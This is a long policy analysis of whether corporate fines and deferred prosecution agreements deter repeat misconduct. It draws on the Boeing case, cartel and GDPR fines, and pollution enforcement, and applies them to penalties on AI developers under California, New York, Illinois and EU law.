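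Large reputational penalties may also encourage secrecy. Alexander and Arlen warn that companies may avoid steps that would bring misconduct to light if they expect to lose heavily when it comes out. A developer that expects to lose $4.6 billion if customers learn of a safety incident has a strong motive not to report it, and a $1 million fine does almost nothing to offset that motive. Regulators could reduce the fine for a company that comes forward, as Arlen has proposed for corporate crime, but they cannot reduce the business it would lose. They could instead make hiding an incident much more expensive than disclosing it, but that would require far larger fines than the state laws now allow.

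## Do companies reoffend after fines and deferred prosecution agreements?

JPMorgan settled four criminal cases with the US Justice Department between 2001 and 2018. Critics often cite records like this one to argue that companies treat fines as a price. If the first penalty had worked, they say, there would have been no second case. But one bank's record cannot show how often other companies reoffend, or whether a bigger fine would have stopped them.

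Most of the evidence comes from American federal cases. Prosecutors settle nearly all of them, either with a guilty plea, which is a conviction, or with a deferred or non-prosecution agreement (DPA or NPA), which is not. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counted 74 guilty pleas, DPAs, NPAs and publicly announced decisions not to prosecute in 2025. The total was close to that of earlier years, although the government recovered less money.

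### How often companies return

In 2019, the advocacy group Public Citizen, which wants more prosecutions, counted 38 repeat cases, very few of which led to a prosecution. Its report *Soft on Corporate Crime* argues that deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements protect companies from the consequences that would deter them. The count is useful as a list of failures, but it omits companies that signed such agreements and stayed out of trouble, so it gives no rate of reoffending.

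In October 2021, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that between 10% and 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved a company that had settled with the department before. This is a share of settlements, so the share of companies that reoffend can be quite different.

Repeat rates look very different depending on whether one counts companies or settlements, so a critic and a defender of DPAs could each cite a correct figure from the same data. Syrena Shirley's *Crime and Punishment* (2023) covers 212 settlements by American public companies from 2001 to 2018. Twenty-two companies had more than one settlement, and four of those had three or four. These numbers imply about 184 companies in all, so about one in eight settled again during the period. Those 22 companies account for nearly a quarter of the settlements.

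Federal prosecutors bring only the most serious cases, and lesser violations are much more common. Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, reviewed 33 studies from several countries, each with at least five years of data on corporate offending. Repeat offending was common in some of the studies, and a small group of companies usually committed a large share of the offences. Hunter (2023) found that 528 of 2,952 companies in Britain had committed half of the recorded environmental violations. Simpson and colleagues (2025) followed 3,385 large American companies from 1996 to 2013, counting alleged fraud, bribery, pollution and anticompetitive conduct. About 85% never or almost never offended, 12.5% offended occasionally, and 2.9% offended often, though less often over time.

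A study of Dutch companies that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals may be the most relevant of these to AI. These companies deal with the same regulators year after year, and an accident at one of their sites could kill people outside the company. Inspectors recorded 11,079 violations at 567 companies between 2007 and 2021. One company in nine had 40 or more violations, and that group committed a third of the total. Some companies improved over the 15 years and others got worse.

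There is also some evidence that repeat offending has increased. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (Lund and Sarin, 2021) found a steep rise between 2001 and 2018 in repeat offenders, defined as public companies that federal prosecutors had pursued more than once in that period. Part of the rise could come from starting the count in 2001, because no company can be a repeat offender that year and the number of companies with a previous case in the count grows every year after that.

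Lund and Sarin also looked for signs of misconduct that do not depend on what prosecutors choose to pursue. They used three kinds of report:

- banks' own reports of suspicious transactions involving insiders, from 2012 to 2019;
- complaints to the federal consumer finance regulator, from 2014 to 2019;
- whistleblowers' tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), from 2011 to 2018.

All three increased. Lund and Sarin acknowledge that people may have become more willing to report misconduct. But complaints about mortgages fell after July 2016 while other complaints rose, which would be odd if consumers were only getting used to a new complaints service. The data are consistent with a real increase in financial misconduct, though they cover first offences as well as repeat ones.

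In Lund and Sarin's study, repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders and paid less relative to their size. Lund and Sarin suspect this is why the fines failed, and recommend more cases against individual executives. The explanation is plausible, but large companies would probably have more repeat cases even if every fine were proportional to company size.

### DPAs compared with guilty pleas

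If companies see a DPA as lenient, those that sign one should reoffend more than those that plead guilty. De Franco, Small and Wahid tested this in *Contemporary Accounting Research*, using nearly 300 American cases from 2000 to 2019. Companies with DPAs or non-prosecution agreements were 13.2% more likely to face a new accusation, according to a press release about the study.

The 13.2% figure could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If 20% of the companies that pleaded guilty faced a new accusation, the rate for the others would be 22.6% on the first reading and 33.2% on the second. With 150 companies in each group, that is a difference of about four companies or about 20. A difference of four would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the second reading seems more likely. If so, the result is serious evidence against DPAs.

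Shirley's results are mixed and partly contradict it. For each company and year, Shirley recorded whether the company committed a crime that the Justice Department prosecuted, and did the same for several lesser kinds of misconduct. Shirley then compared the years before and after a company's first settlement, controlling for fixed differences between companies and for trends that affected all of them. The analysis counts non-prosecution agreements as deferred prosecution agreements.

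| Misconduct in a given year | Change after a DPA or NPA | Change after a guilty plea | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime prosecuted by the Justice Department | −14 points | +2 points | 4% |
| Accounting misconduct punished by the SEC | −8 points | 0 | 12% |
| Violation of federal, state or local regulations | +7 points | 0 | 12% |
| Accounts corrected because of fraud or irregularity | +3 points | +6 points | 31% |

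Shirley concludes that deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) deter major misconduct better than guilty pleas, but that regulatory violations become more common after DPAs. Only the gap in prosecuted crimes is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the gap in regulatory violations could easily be due to chance.

Even the gap in prosecuted crimes looks weaker because the two groups had mostly committed different crimes. Of 43 foreign bribery cases, 38 ended in a DPA or NPA, while 30 of 34 environmental cases ended in a guilty plea. When Shirley looked only at financial crimes, prosecuted crime fell by 18 points after DPAs and 21 points after guilty pleas, so DPAs no longer had an advantage. Regulatory violations rose more after guilty pleas than after DPAs. These estimates are rough because only 18 of the 111 financial cases ended in a guilty plea.

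Shirley's measure of crime may itself overstate any fall in crime after a settlement. It appears to include the original offence, which took place before the settlement, so measured crime would fall somewhat even if the settlement changed nothing. That fall would be larger for a bribery scheme that ran for six years than for a single spill. The measure may also miss new crimes, because the data run for only two years beyond the latest settlements and Shirley estimates that punishment usually comes two to four years after misconduct ends.

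In Shirley's sample, 88 of the 127 DPAs and NPAs called for a new or better compliance programme, and 36 called for an independent monitor, who reports on whether the company is obeying the law. Neither term made a statistically significant difference to later crime.

Monitors may still reduce violations while they are in place. Shirley reports that Gallo, Lynch and Tomy's *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (2023) found fewer violations at companies with DPAs and NPAs during the monitor's term and more after it ended. Becker's theory predicts this pattern, because the chance of being caught rises for a few years and then drops. The result is harder to reconcile with the Justice Department's claim in 2012 that DPAs have a "truly transformative effect" on companies.

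### The Boeing case

Boeing, unlike most of the companies in these studies, made a product whose failure could kill hundreds of people at once. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021, federal prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging it had deceived the aviation regulator about flight-control software involved in both crashes.

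Prosecutors deferred the charge for three years under a DPA. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, including a $244 million fine, with the rest going to airlines and the victims' families as compensation. It also promised to strengthen its programme to prevent and detect fraud. The agreement did not impose an independent monitor.

On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. That May, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to implement the promised compliance programme. They did not base this claim on the blowout. Boeing denied breaking the agreement, but in July it agreed to plead guilty, pay a second fine and accept a monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December, partly because of how the government planned to choose the monitor.

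The Justice Department then gave up on a conviction. It signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing on 29 May 2025 and asked the court to dismiss the charge, according to the department's case page for *United States v. Boeing Company*. Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation, and its own safety and quality work (Fortune, 2025). It could also choose its own compliance consultant.

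Judge O'Connor dismissed the criminal charge against Boeing on 6 November 2025, which Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025) called a victory for the company. The families' lawyer reports in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the judge thought the agreement was against the public interest but found no legal basis for blocking it.

The Fifth Circuit had already rejected the families' challenge to the 2021 agreement as premature, saying that a court could consider their objections when prosecutors moved to drop the charge (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Fifth Circuit Rules that Victims' Families' Challenge to the Boeing Deferred Prosecution*). Prosecutors later did so, and on 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) held that the Justice Department had not violated the families' rights. In May it refused to rehear the case, saying that it had no jurisdiction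 to review the dismissal (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing will avoid prosecution over the crashes as long as it keeps to the 2025 agreement, according to the trade publication ch-aviation.

Pressure from investors has weakened too. Shareholders sued Boeing, alleging that it had overstated its commitment to safety before the blowout, but in July 2026 an appeals court ruled that they could not proceed as a class (Reuters, *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout*, 2026). Many investors with small losses will not find it worth suing alone.

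Boeing is close to an ideal example for critics of DPAs. Prosecutors said that it had broken its first agreement, yet it ended up with a second one that did not require a guilty plea. A DPA deters further violations mainly through the threat to revive the charges, and companies will take that threat less seriously after seeing what happened to Boeing. *An Equilibrium Model of Deferred Prosecution Agreements* (Grenadier and Grenadier, 2024) describes how breaking an agreement may look far worse than keeping it when a company signs, but become more attractive as the prospects of a prosecution change. The public record does not show that Boeing made such a calculation.

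The case is weaker evidence about fines. The regulator grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, more than 80 times the 2021 fine. If losses that large did not make Boeing fix its compliance programme within three years, a fine of $500 million or $1 billion probably would not have either. Boeing's trouble may have come more from how managers ran the company than from how they weighed penalties against profits.

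It is unclear whether Boeing reoffended. Prosecutors accused it of failing to carry out reforms but never charged it with a second crime. A researcher might still call Boeing a repeat offender by counting its two settlements, in 2021 and 2025, instead of new crimes.

### Why a reoffending rate does not measure deterrence

A reoffending rate alone can't establish whether penalties deterred companies, because it doesn't compare what the companies did with what they would have done without the penalties. Several things besides deterrence also raise or lower the rate.

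The simplest reason a company can look like a repeat offender is its size. A company with 100 factories, each with an independent 1% chance of a violation in a given year, has a 63% chance of at least one violation that year. A company with a single, badly run factory might have a 5% chance. The larger company will look like the repeat offender even though each of its factories is one-fifth as likely to have a violation. Kluin and colleagues report that American companies with more facilities had more environmental violations in total but fewer per facility.

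Regulators also watch companies with a record more closely. A regulator that finds a serious violation usually goes back to check that the company has fixed it, and may find others on the second visit. If 30% of the companies in each of two groups reoffend, but regulators catch 60% of the offenders in one group and 20% in the other, the recorded rates will be 18% and 6%. A DPA with a monitor puts a company in the closely watched group, so DPAs could look worse than guilty pleas in the data because they come with better supervision. Kluin and colleagues warn that official records are biased and miss much offending.

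Prosecutors do not grant DPAs at random, either. An earlier paper by De Franco and colleagues, *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance* (2019), lists the factors that federal guidelines tell prosecutors to weigh when deciding whether to grant one. Cooperation with the investigation often counts most. Other factors include whether the company reported itself, how good its compliance system was, whether it had offended before, and how much a prosecution would hurt employees and other bystanders. Most of these favour companies that were less likely to reoffend anyway, which would make DPAs look more effective than they are. Concern for bystanders favours very large companies, which have more opportunities to offend, so it would make DPAs look less effective. In Shirley's sample, companies with DPAs had on average nearly three times the assets of those that pleaded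 guilty.

Shirley reduces this problem by comparing each company with its own past, but says that unobserved differences between the two groups could still explain the results. *Ethics of Deferred Prosecution Agreements for MNEs Culpable of Foreign Corruption* concludes that DPAs do not foster ethical behaviour, based on legal literature and cases of multinationals that reoffended. This evidence is more vulnerable to the same problem, because cases of reoffending after a DPA cannot show that a guilty plea would have prevented it.

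Reoffending data leave out the companies that a penalty deters from ever offending. If 200 of 1,000 companies break a weak law and 60 of them do so a second time, the reoffending rate is 30%. Under a much tougher law, only the 40 most reckless or desperate companies might offend, and 20 of them might do so again. The reoffending rate would rise to 50%, even though the number of offences would fall from 260 to 60. The reoffending rate alone therefore can't show how well a penalty deters companies in general, because it can be high when deterrence is strong and low when there is none.

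Studies that follow the same companies over time come closer to measuring the effect of a penalty. Several papers in the review by Kluin and colleagues found that past violations predict future ones. This may only mean that some companies are persistently worse than others, though critics sometimes treat it as proof that penalties fail. In workplace safety data, Simpson and Schell (2009) found that companies with more past violations also had more later ones than other companies did, yet the companies in the sample had fewer violations in later years than in earlier ones. For example, a company that goes from ten violations to six has improved, even though it still has more than a company that went from two to one.

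The review found limited and mixed evidence on whether sanctions reduce reoffending. Three of its studies, including Simpson and Koper (1992) on antitrust offenders, found that certain laws or types of sanction lowered the risk. Hunter (2023) and Simpson and colleagues (2007) found little effect on environmental reoffending. The results may depend on the offence, the agency and the severity of the punishment. They do not support the claim that companies always ignore penalties, and they give only modest support to the expectation that a fine will reform the company that pays it.

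### Repeat dealings with a few AI developers

There are too few frontier developers for their reoffending rate to ever mean much. If regulators fined two developers and one broke the law again, the rate would be 50%. The studies are more useful for suggesting what could go wrong after a first fine.

Because size affects how many violations a company has, a developer's violations per release are probably a better measure than its total. A developer that breaks its safety framework on one of ten releases in a year has a much better record than one that breaks it on one of two, though each has a single violation. Severity also matters more here than in most industries, because one reckless release of a very dangerous model could do more harm than dozens of late reports.

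Some findings suggest that young, founder-controlled companies may be more likely to reoffend. Hunter found that companies were more likely to break environmental law again if they were newer when they first offended, and several of the leading AI developers are only a few years old. Simpson and Koper (1997) found that offending declined after a change of chief executive. An ordinary company's board can replace its chief executive, but this would be much harder at a developer whose founders hold most of the votes.

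Dealing with the same few companies repeatedly should help regulators. After investigating a developer once, an attorney general's office knows which documents exist and which managers approve releases, and it can check whether promised reforms took place. Research on monitors suggests this works best if the scrutiny continues. The yearly audits required in Illinois will provide some of that scrutiny, whether or not the developer has broken the law. California has no such requirement, so its attorney general would have to negotiate for monitoring in a settlement.

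Regulators may still go easy on a repeat offender that many others depend on, for the reasons Coffee gave. The United States has one large maker of passenger jets and also relies on it for military aircraft, so any administration has a reason to avoid harming it.

In New York and Illinois, a developer that settles its first case without admitting a violation might avoid the higher maximum penalty for a repeat violation. Its lawyers can argue in the next case that there was no first violation, so the maximum is still $1 million. An attorney general can guard against this by refusing to settle unless the developer admits the violation and agrees that it will count in any later case. A developer fined in one state might also count as a first offender in the other.

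## How far actual penalties fall short of optimal ones

To judge whether fines were too small, which reoffending rates cannot show, economists have estimated the fine that would have deterred a violation and compared it with what the company paid. They have done this most carefully for cartels, in which competing companies secretly agree to keep prices high. Because a cartel's profit comes from the price rise, researchers can estimate both the gain and the harm from sales figures. Nobody can yet make such estimates for an unsafe AI release, but the cartel studies show how much the comparison depends on a few assumptions.

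### Fines on cartels

In *Does Crime Pay?*, which restates results they first published in 2012, Connor and Lande (2019) find that cartels prosecuted in the United States have paid far less than the optimal penalty, which is the harm divided by the chance of being caught and convicted. They measured harm by the overcharge, the extra amount customers paid because of the cartel, and put the chance at 25% to 30%. For each of 75 cartels, they added up the fines on companies and executives, the settlements of private lawsuits, and any time executives spent in prison or under house arrest, valued at $6 million a year, and compared the total with the optimal penalty.

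Using median figures, Connor and Lande found that the sanctions were 9% to 12% of the optimal level. The range was 16% to 21% when they used means, which a few very harmful cartels pull upwards. Only one cartel may have paid more than the optimal amount, and one other probably paid about the right amount. They concluded that American penalties should be about five times as high. Valuing a year in prison at $60 million would not have changed their conclusions much, partly because nobody was confined in 48 of the 75 cases.

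Even cartels that were caught typically faced sanctions smaller than the harm they caused. If the chance of punishment is 30%, a sanction equal to 12% of the optimal penalty is 40% of the harm, so a typical cartel kept more than half of its overcharges. Connor and Lande left out legal costs and damage to reputation, which they believed were small. These would have to be larger than all the measured sanctions combined to bring the total up to the harm.

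In *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe*, Monnier and Combe (2011) compared the fines in 64 European Commission decisions between 1975 and 2009 with the cartels' illegal profits, and judged the fines moderate whatever the probability of detection. Only one of the 64 was high enough to deter, according to a summary in *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?* by Allain, Boyer and colleagues (2013). Allain and colleagues' own results were much more favourable. They found that between about 30% and 80% of 121 fines on individual companies from 2005 to 2010 were high enough, depending on the assumptions.

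### Why the estimates disagree

The results differ partly because the Commission raised its fines over time and Allain and colleagues studied only recent ones. A larger part of the difference comes from how each study treats a cartel's duration.

Monnier and Combe divided the profit from the cartel's whole life by the chance of detection in a single year. Allain and colleagues argue that a company decides each year whether to stay in the cartel. Staying brings another year's extra profit, g, and another year's chance, p, of having to pay the fine, F. The company leaves if F is greater than g / p, so only one year's profit matters.

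Suppose a cartel earns a company an extra €10 million a year for six years and has a 15% chance of being detected each year. The chance that it is detected within the six years is then 62%.

| Method | Calculation | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| Six years' profit, one year's chance of detection | €60 million ÷ 15% | €400 million |
| One year's profit, one year's chance of detection | €10 million ÷ 15% | €67 million |
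| Six years' profit, six years' chance of detection | €60 million ÷ 62% | €96 million |

A fine of €100 million looks far too low by the calculation in the top row but sufficient by the other two. Allain and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the €400 million figure counts six years of profit but only one year of risk. However, their model assumes that a company faces no further risk once it quits the cartel, although regulators can fine a cartel after it has ended.

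This dispute does not affect Connor and Lande's result, because their 25% to 30% is the chance that a cartel is ever caught and convicted. Disagreement about the size of the overcharge matters more to their result. They report a median of 23% across 1,705 estimates, some for cartels in the eighteenth century. Two of Allain's co-authors reanalysed an earlier version of the same data, correcting for publication bias and errors in the estimates, and found a median of about 14%.

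How the European fines compare with optimal ones depends heavily on the size of the overcharge. The shares below assume a 15% annual chance of detection, a normal mark-up of 10% over cost, and customers who buy about 1% less when the price rises by 1%.

| Assumed overcharge | Share of the 121 fines high enough to deter |
|---|---|
| 5% | 83% |
| 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 33% |

The chance of detection matters about as much. If the overcharge and the normal mark-up are both 20%, the share of fines that are adequate rises from 33% to 60% when the assumed annual chance of detection rises from 10% to 20%. Researchers can estimate that chance only from the cartels that authorities eventually found, so nobody knows which figure is right.

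Allain and colleagues also mostly used the Commission's starting amounts, before any reduction for cooperation. Final fines look even less adequate. *Do European fines deter price fixing?*, a VoxEU column on research by the think tank Bruegel, compares the final fines of 63 companies with their extra profits, discounting both to the date when each cartel began. On cautious assumptions, 27 of the fines were smaller than the profit. On higher estimates of profit, 81% were. A company with such a fine would have gained from the cartel even if it had known from the start that the Commission would catch it.

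Delay accounts for some of the shortfall. The column reports that a cartel case took four to six years from the start of the investigation, so a company could expect its punishment 10 to 20 years after deciding to break the law. By then, the managers responsible would often have changed jobs or retired. Halving the length of investigations would have raised the value of the average fine by about 10%.

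The studies suggest that European cartel fines were mostly too low before 2005 and that perhaps half of the later ones were adequate before reductions for cooperation. Allain and colleagues also found that some fines were much too high and others much too low, so raising the average would not by itself have fixed the problem.

A legal cap can also reduce a fine. European law limits a cartel fine to 10% of a company's annual turnover, and Allain and colleagues report that companies reached this limit in four of the 13 largest recent cases. The cap reduced the fine for one of them, Solexis, from €31 million to €25.6 million. The AI Act's corresponding limit for general-purpose models is 3%.

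### Discounts in bribery settlements

American prosecutors calculate a recommended range for the fine in most corporate cases, then often settle for less. Haugh and McCartney's *DPA Discounts* measures the difference in 55 deferred and non-prosecution agreements (DPAs and NPAs) over foreign bribery signed since 2011. In 44 of them, the company paid less than the bottom of the range, and in none did it pay more than the top. The average discount was 24% off the bottom of the range, and the median was 25%.

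The recommended range starts from a base fine, which depends largely on what the company gained. Prosecutors multiply the base fine by two numbers to get the bottom and top of the range. These multipliers reflect how blameworthy the company was, based on factors such as its size, its record, the involvement of senior managers and its cooperation. The telecommunications company VimpelCom, which took part in paying bribes in Uzbekistan, had a base fine of $523 million, equal to its gain. Multipliers of 1.6 and 3.2 gave a range of $837 million to $1.67 billion. VimpelCom paid $460 million, which was 45% below the bottom of the range and less than it had gained.

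In 16 of the 44 agreements that stated a base fine, the penalty was lower than that amount. Some of these companies may have profited from bribery even though prosecutors caught them. But Haugh and McCartney note that companies often make other payments, such as surrendering profits or paying civil fines, which could bring the total above the base fine.

A discount can strengthen deterrence if it persuades companies to cooperate and so helps prosecutors catch more of them. To make up for a 25% discount, the chance of paying has to rise by a third, for example from 15% to 20%. The discount encourages cooperation only if companies have to cooperate to get it. Haugh and McCartney found that the blameworthiness score, which includes cooperation, did not help predict what a company paid once they accounted for its base fine. They concluded that a discount of about 25% had become a habit at the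 Justice Department.

A more innocent explanation may be that many of these companies qualified for a standard discount. For most of this period, official policy allowed a discount of up to 25% for companies that cooperated fully but had not reported themselves, and companies that sign these agreements have usually cooperated. Either way, a company planning a bribe could expect to pay about a quarter less than the guidelines recommended. The reduction might now be larger, because in January 2023 the department raised the maximum discount to 50% for companies that do not report themselves and 75% for those that do.

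The state AI laws have no comparable guidelines, so an attorney general who settles with a developer will have no published range to depart from. A 25% discount on a $1 million fine would hardly matter to a large developer, but in Europe the same discount could take $75 million off a $300 million fine.

### Fines imposed and fines paid

Data protection law is the closest European precedent for the AI Act's fines. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows regulators to fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020) found that most early fines were far below those limits, between about €400 and €163,000, though a few were several million euros. Even the largest fines in its sample were small compared with the losses that a big data breach can cause, which other researchers have estimated at hundreds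 of millions or more. The sample left out some of the largest cases, and the comparison is much rougher than the cartel estimates because most of the fined companies had not caused a breach that large.

Regulators later imposed much larger fines. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), fines totaled about €7.1 billion by January 2026, including €4.04 billion in Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. The largest fines concerned transfers of data abroad and consent to advertising.

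Companies do not always pay fines when regulators announce them. Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?* cites a report by the Irish broadcaster RTE that companies had paid €20 million of the more than €4 billion in fines imposed in Ireland, or about 0.5%. Appeals explain at least part of the difference, so companies may still pay much of the rest, but they have the use of the money until they do.

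Some of these fines may never be paid in full. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon, one of the largest ever imposed under the GDPR, and sent the case back to the regulator. The court agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not considered whether Amazon acted intentionally or negligently, or whether other corrective measures would have been enough. A developer estimating its expected penalty under the AI Act would reasonably allow for years of appeals and some chance that a court annuls the fine because of a similar mistake.

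### State fines and developers' revenue

Comparing AI fines with the optimal level requires an estimate of what a developer gains by breaking the rules. Revenue gives a sense of scale. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, a $1 million fine equals about 8 minutes of revenue, and a $3 million fine about 23 minutes.

Revenue overstates the gain from an early release, though, because a developer that delays a new model still sells its existing ones, and because serving customers costs money. Anthropic made an operating loss in that same quarter, according to Fortune. G depends on the extra revenue the new model would bring in during the delay, minus the extra cost of serving it.

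Neither figure is public, so the estimates below use three sets of assumptions. They start from monthly revenue of $5.67 billion, a third of Anthropic's quarterly total. The last two columns show how many violations would have to be proved for maximum fines to offset the gain from releasing a month early.

| Extra revenue from the new model | Share of it that is profit | Gain from one month (G) | Violations needed, California | Violations needed, New York or Illinois |
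|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | $28 million | 29 | 11 |
| 10% | 40% | $227 million | 227 | 77 |
| 25% | 60% | $850 million | 850 | 284 |

Fewer violations would be enough in New York and Illinois because the maximum fine there rises to $3 million after the first violation. If all three states fined the developer for the same conduct, 33 violations would offset the middle estimate. How courts will count violations is unsettled, but a single early release is unlikely to produce that many.

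The true gain could lie outside this range. It would be smaller if customers waited for the new model and then bought as much as they would have anyway, and larger if they signed long contracts with a rival during the delay or if the developer were racing for a much bigger prize.

These figures also assume that the developer is certain to pay. If the chance of paying is one in ten, a fine would have to exceed $2.27 billion to deter a release worth $227 million. California's $1 million maximum for one violation is about 0.04% of that, and about 0.35% of the fine required on the lowest estimate. The cartels in Connor and Lande's study paid a median of 9% to 12% of the optimal penalty, which the study based on harm, usually a more demanding standard than the violator's gain. For a breach that delays a profitable model, the state fines fall much further short than the cartel penalties did.

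### Turnover caps and fast growth

A cap based on turnover rises as a company grows, but with a delay. The AI Act's 3% applies to turnover in the preceding financial year, so the maximum equals eleven days' revenue only if revenue is steady. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times its revenue a year earlier, which was $1.4 billion according to Fortune's figures. If a developer's annual turnover grows twelvefold, 3% of last year's turnover is only 0.25% of this year's, which is less than one day's revenue.

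Suppose a developer's turnover rises from $2 billion in one year to $24 billion in the next. In the second year it releases a model a month early, which gains it $80 million on the middle assumptions above. If the Commission fines it before that year ends, the maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's turnover, or $60 million. The early release is therefore profitable even if the developer is certain to receive the maximum fine.

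The cap can rise while the Commission investigates a fast-growing company. In European cartel cases, the preceding year is the one before the Commission's decision, not the one before the violation. If the same reading applies to AI, a fine imposed on this developer a year later could reach 3% of $24 billion, or $720 million, and would deter the release if the developer thought its chance of paying was above 11%. But this works only if the developer expects the growth when it decides whether to release, and by the time it pays, it may already have won the customers it was racing for.

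Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face a larger fine relative to its AI revenue than a company that sells only AI, because its turnover also includes advertising and cloud computing. That turnover is roughly $400 billion a year, so the maximum fine of 3% would be about $12 billion. If Alphabet's AI models brought in $20 billion a year, the maximum fine would equal more than seven months of their revenue. On the middle assumptions, delaying a new model by a month would cost the company about $67 million, so even a 0.6% chance of paying the maximum fine would be enough to deter an early release.

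These figures probably exaggerate the difference between the two companies. Google uses its models in its search engine and other products, so a delay could cost it far more than lost sales of the models. The calculation also assumes that the Commission may count the turnover of the whole group. Even so, a fine of the same percentage of turnover is a much greater threat to a developer inside a large, established company than to a young one that earns nearly all its revenue from AI. The American caps, by contrast, are weakest against large companies. California's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, which Alphabet takes in about every 80 seconds.

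### How bargaining lowered the state caps

Earlier versions of the California and New York laws set maximum fines ten times as high as the final versions. California's SB 53 would have allowed fines of up to $10 million, and New York's RAISE Act up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Both states lowered the maximums during negotiations over the bill as a whole.

California's legislators wanted SB 53 to become law where SB 1047 had failed. Governor Newsom convened a group of experts after vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, and SB 53 was meant to put their recommendations into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis, describes the resulting bill as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency. It lists the cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among several changes that legislators made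 to address opponents' concerns.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other industry groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Besides lowering the cap on penalties, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, exempted reasonable statements made in good faith, and let developers keep their assessments of internal risks out of public view. These other concessions suggest that opponents feared the cost of compliance, the bill's reach over smaller companies and punishment for honest mistakes, all of which would do less damage under a lower cap.

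The supporters included civil society groups, labour organisations, AI safety groups and Anthropic. For those who mainly wanted developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents, a smaller fine was probably an acceptable concession to get these duties into law. The concession made less sense for anyone who hoped the fine itself would deter unsafe releases.

New York's legislature passed its bill with the higher fines, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that brought it closer to California's law. She presented the result as a common standard for two of the country's leading technology states. Developers had complained that different rules in each state would be costly to follow. That is a better reason to match definitions and reporting duties than to match fines, since a company can follow one set of rules in both states even if the penalties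 differ.

The reductions weakened deterrence for the smaller delays. For a release worth $28 million, the original fines would have offset the gain after two proven violations in New York and three in California. It now takes 11 in New York and 29 in California. For a release worth $227 million, the original fines would have offset the gain after nine violations in New York and 23 in California. If the developer had a one in ten chance of paying, even New York's original fines would have required 11 violations to deter the $28 million release and 77 to deter the $227 million one.

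## Do companies comply more when expected penalties rise?

The more strongly companies respond to the size of a fine, the more the lower caps in California and New York weakened deterrence. Simple comparisons are misleading because regulators inspect and fine the worst offenders most often, so companies with more penalties usually have more violations too. Researchers need cases where the penalty changed for reasons other than the company's conduct, or a way to correct for that conduct. Most studies that meet this standard are about pollution and workplace safety, where agencies have kept detailed records on thousands of sites.

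### Fines on paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution at 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills had to report their discharges every month, so the data include violations that no inspector had found. Over the nine years there were 423 violations and only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000 each, or about $2,700 per violation.

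Shimshack and Ward estimated that a fine on any mill reduced the chance of a violation across the state by about 64% in the following year. They accounted for seasons, trends over time, and regulators' tendency to target mills that violate more. The fined mill improved only slightly more than other mills in the state, and the difference could be due to chance. In the second year the reduction was about 27%, but this was not statistically significant.

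Mill managers do not know how likely a fine is, so they estimate it from what happens to other mills. If a regulator has not fined anyone for years, they may suspect that it never will. After a single fine, every manager in the state raises their estimate of p, the chance of having to pay.

Most of the deterrence came from there being a fine at all, and the size of the fine mattered much less. Shimshack and Ward found that a 1% larger fine reduced violations by 0.11%. If the same relationship held for large changes, a fine ten times as big would cut violations by about a further 22%, which is still worthwhile.

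Regulators also issued 44 formal orders and notices that carried no fine. In the uncorrected data, mills that had received one were more likely to break their limits over the following year. After correcting for targeting, the researchers could detect no effect in either direction. An extra inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an extra fine. These results suggest that the fine matters at least as much as the process around it, although a fine may also attract publicity that an order does not.

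With only 24 fines, from eight regulators, mills may have improved after fines for other reasons. It is less likely that a bad spell was simply ending anyway, because bad spells lasted about three months and fines came more than five months after the violation on average. It is harder to rule out that a newly determined regulator both imposed the fine and pressured mills in ways that were not recorded.

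Raising the legal maximum penalty can also reduce violations, and it is closer to what state legislators decide when they set a cap. Shimshack and Ward cite a 2002 study by Sarah Stafford, who found fewer hazardous-waste violations after the maximum penalty increased. Stafford had no data on the fines regulators imposed, so companies may have been responding to the announcement of the higher maximum or to tougher enforcement that followed it.

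In a later study, Shimshack and Ward found that enforcement also led mills to cut pollution further below their limits. Discharges vary from month to month, so a mill that wants to avoid an accidental violation has to aim well below the limit. A developer unsure how its model will perform in a safety test might similarly aim to do better than the test requires.

### Fines that rise for repeat violators

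American air pollution law relies heavily on escalation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state agencies label plants with serious or repeated violations "high priority violators". A plant loses the label only after fixing every outstanding violation, including minor ones.

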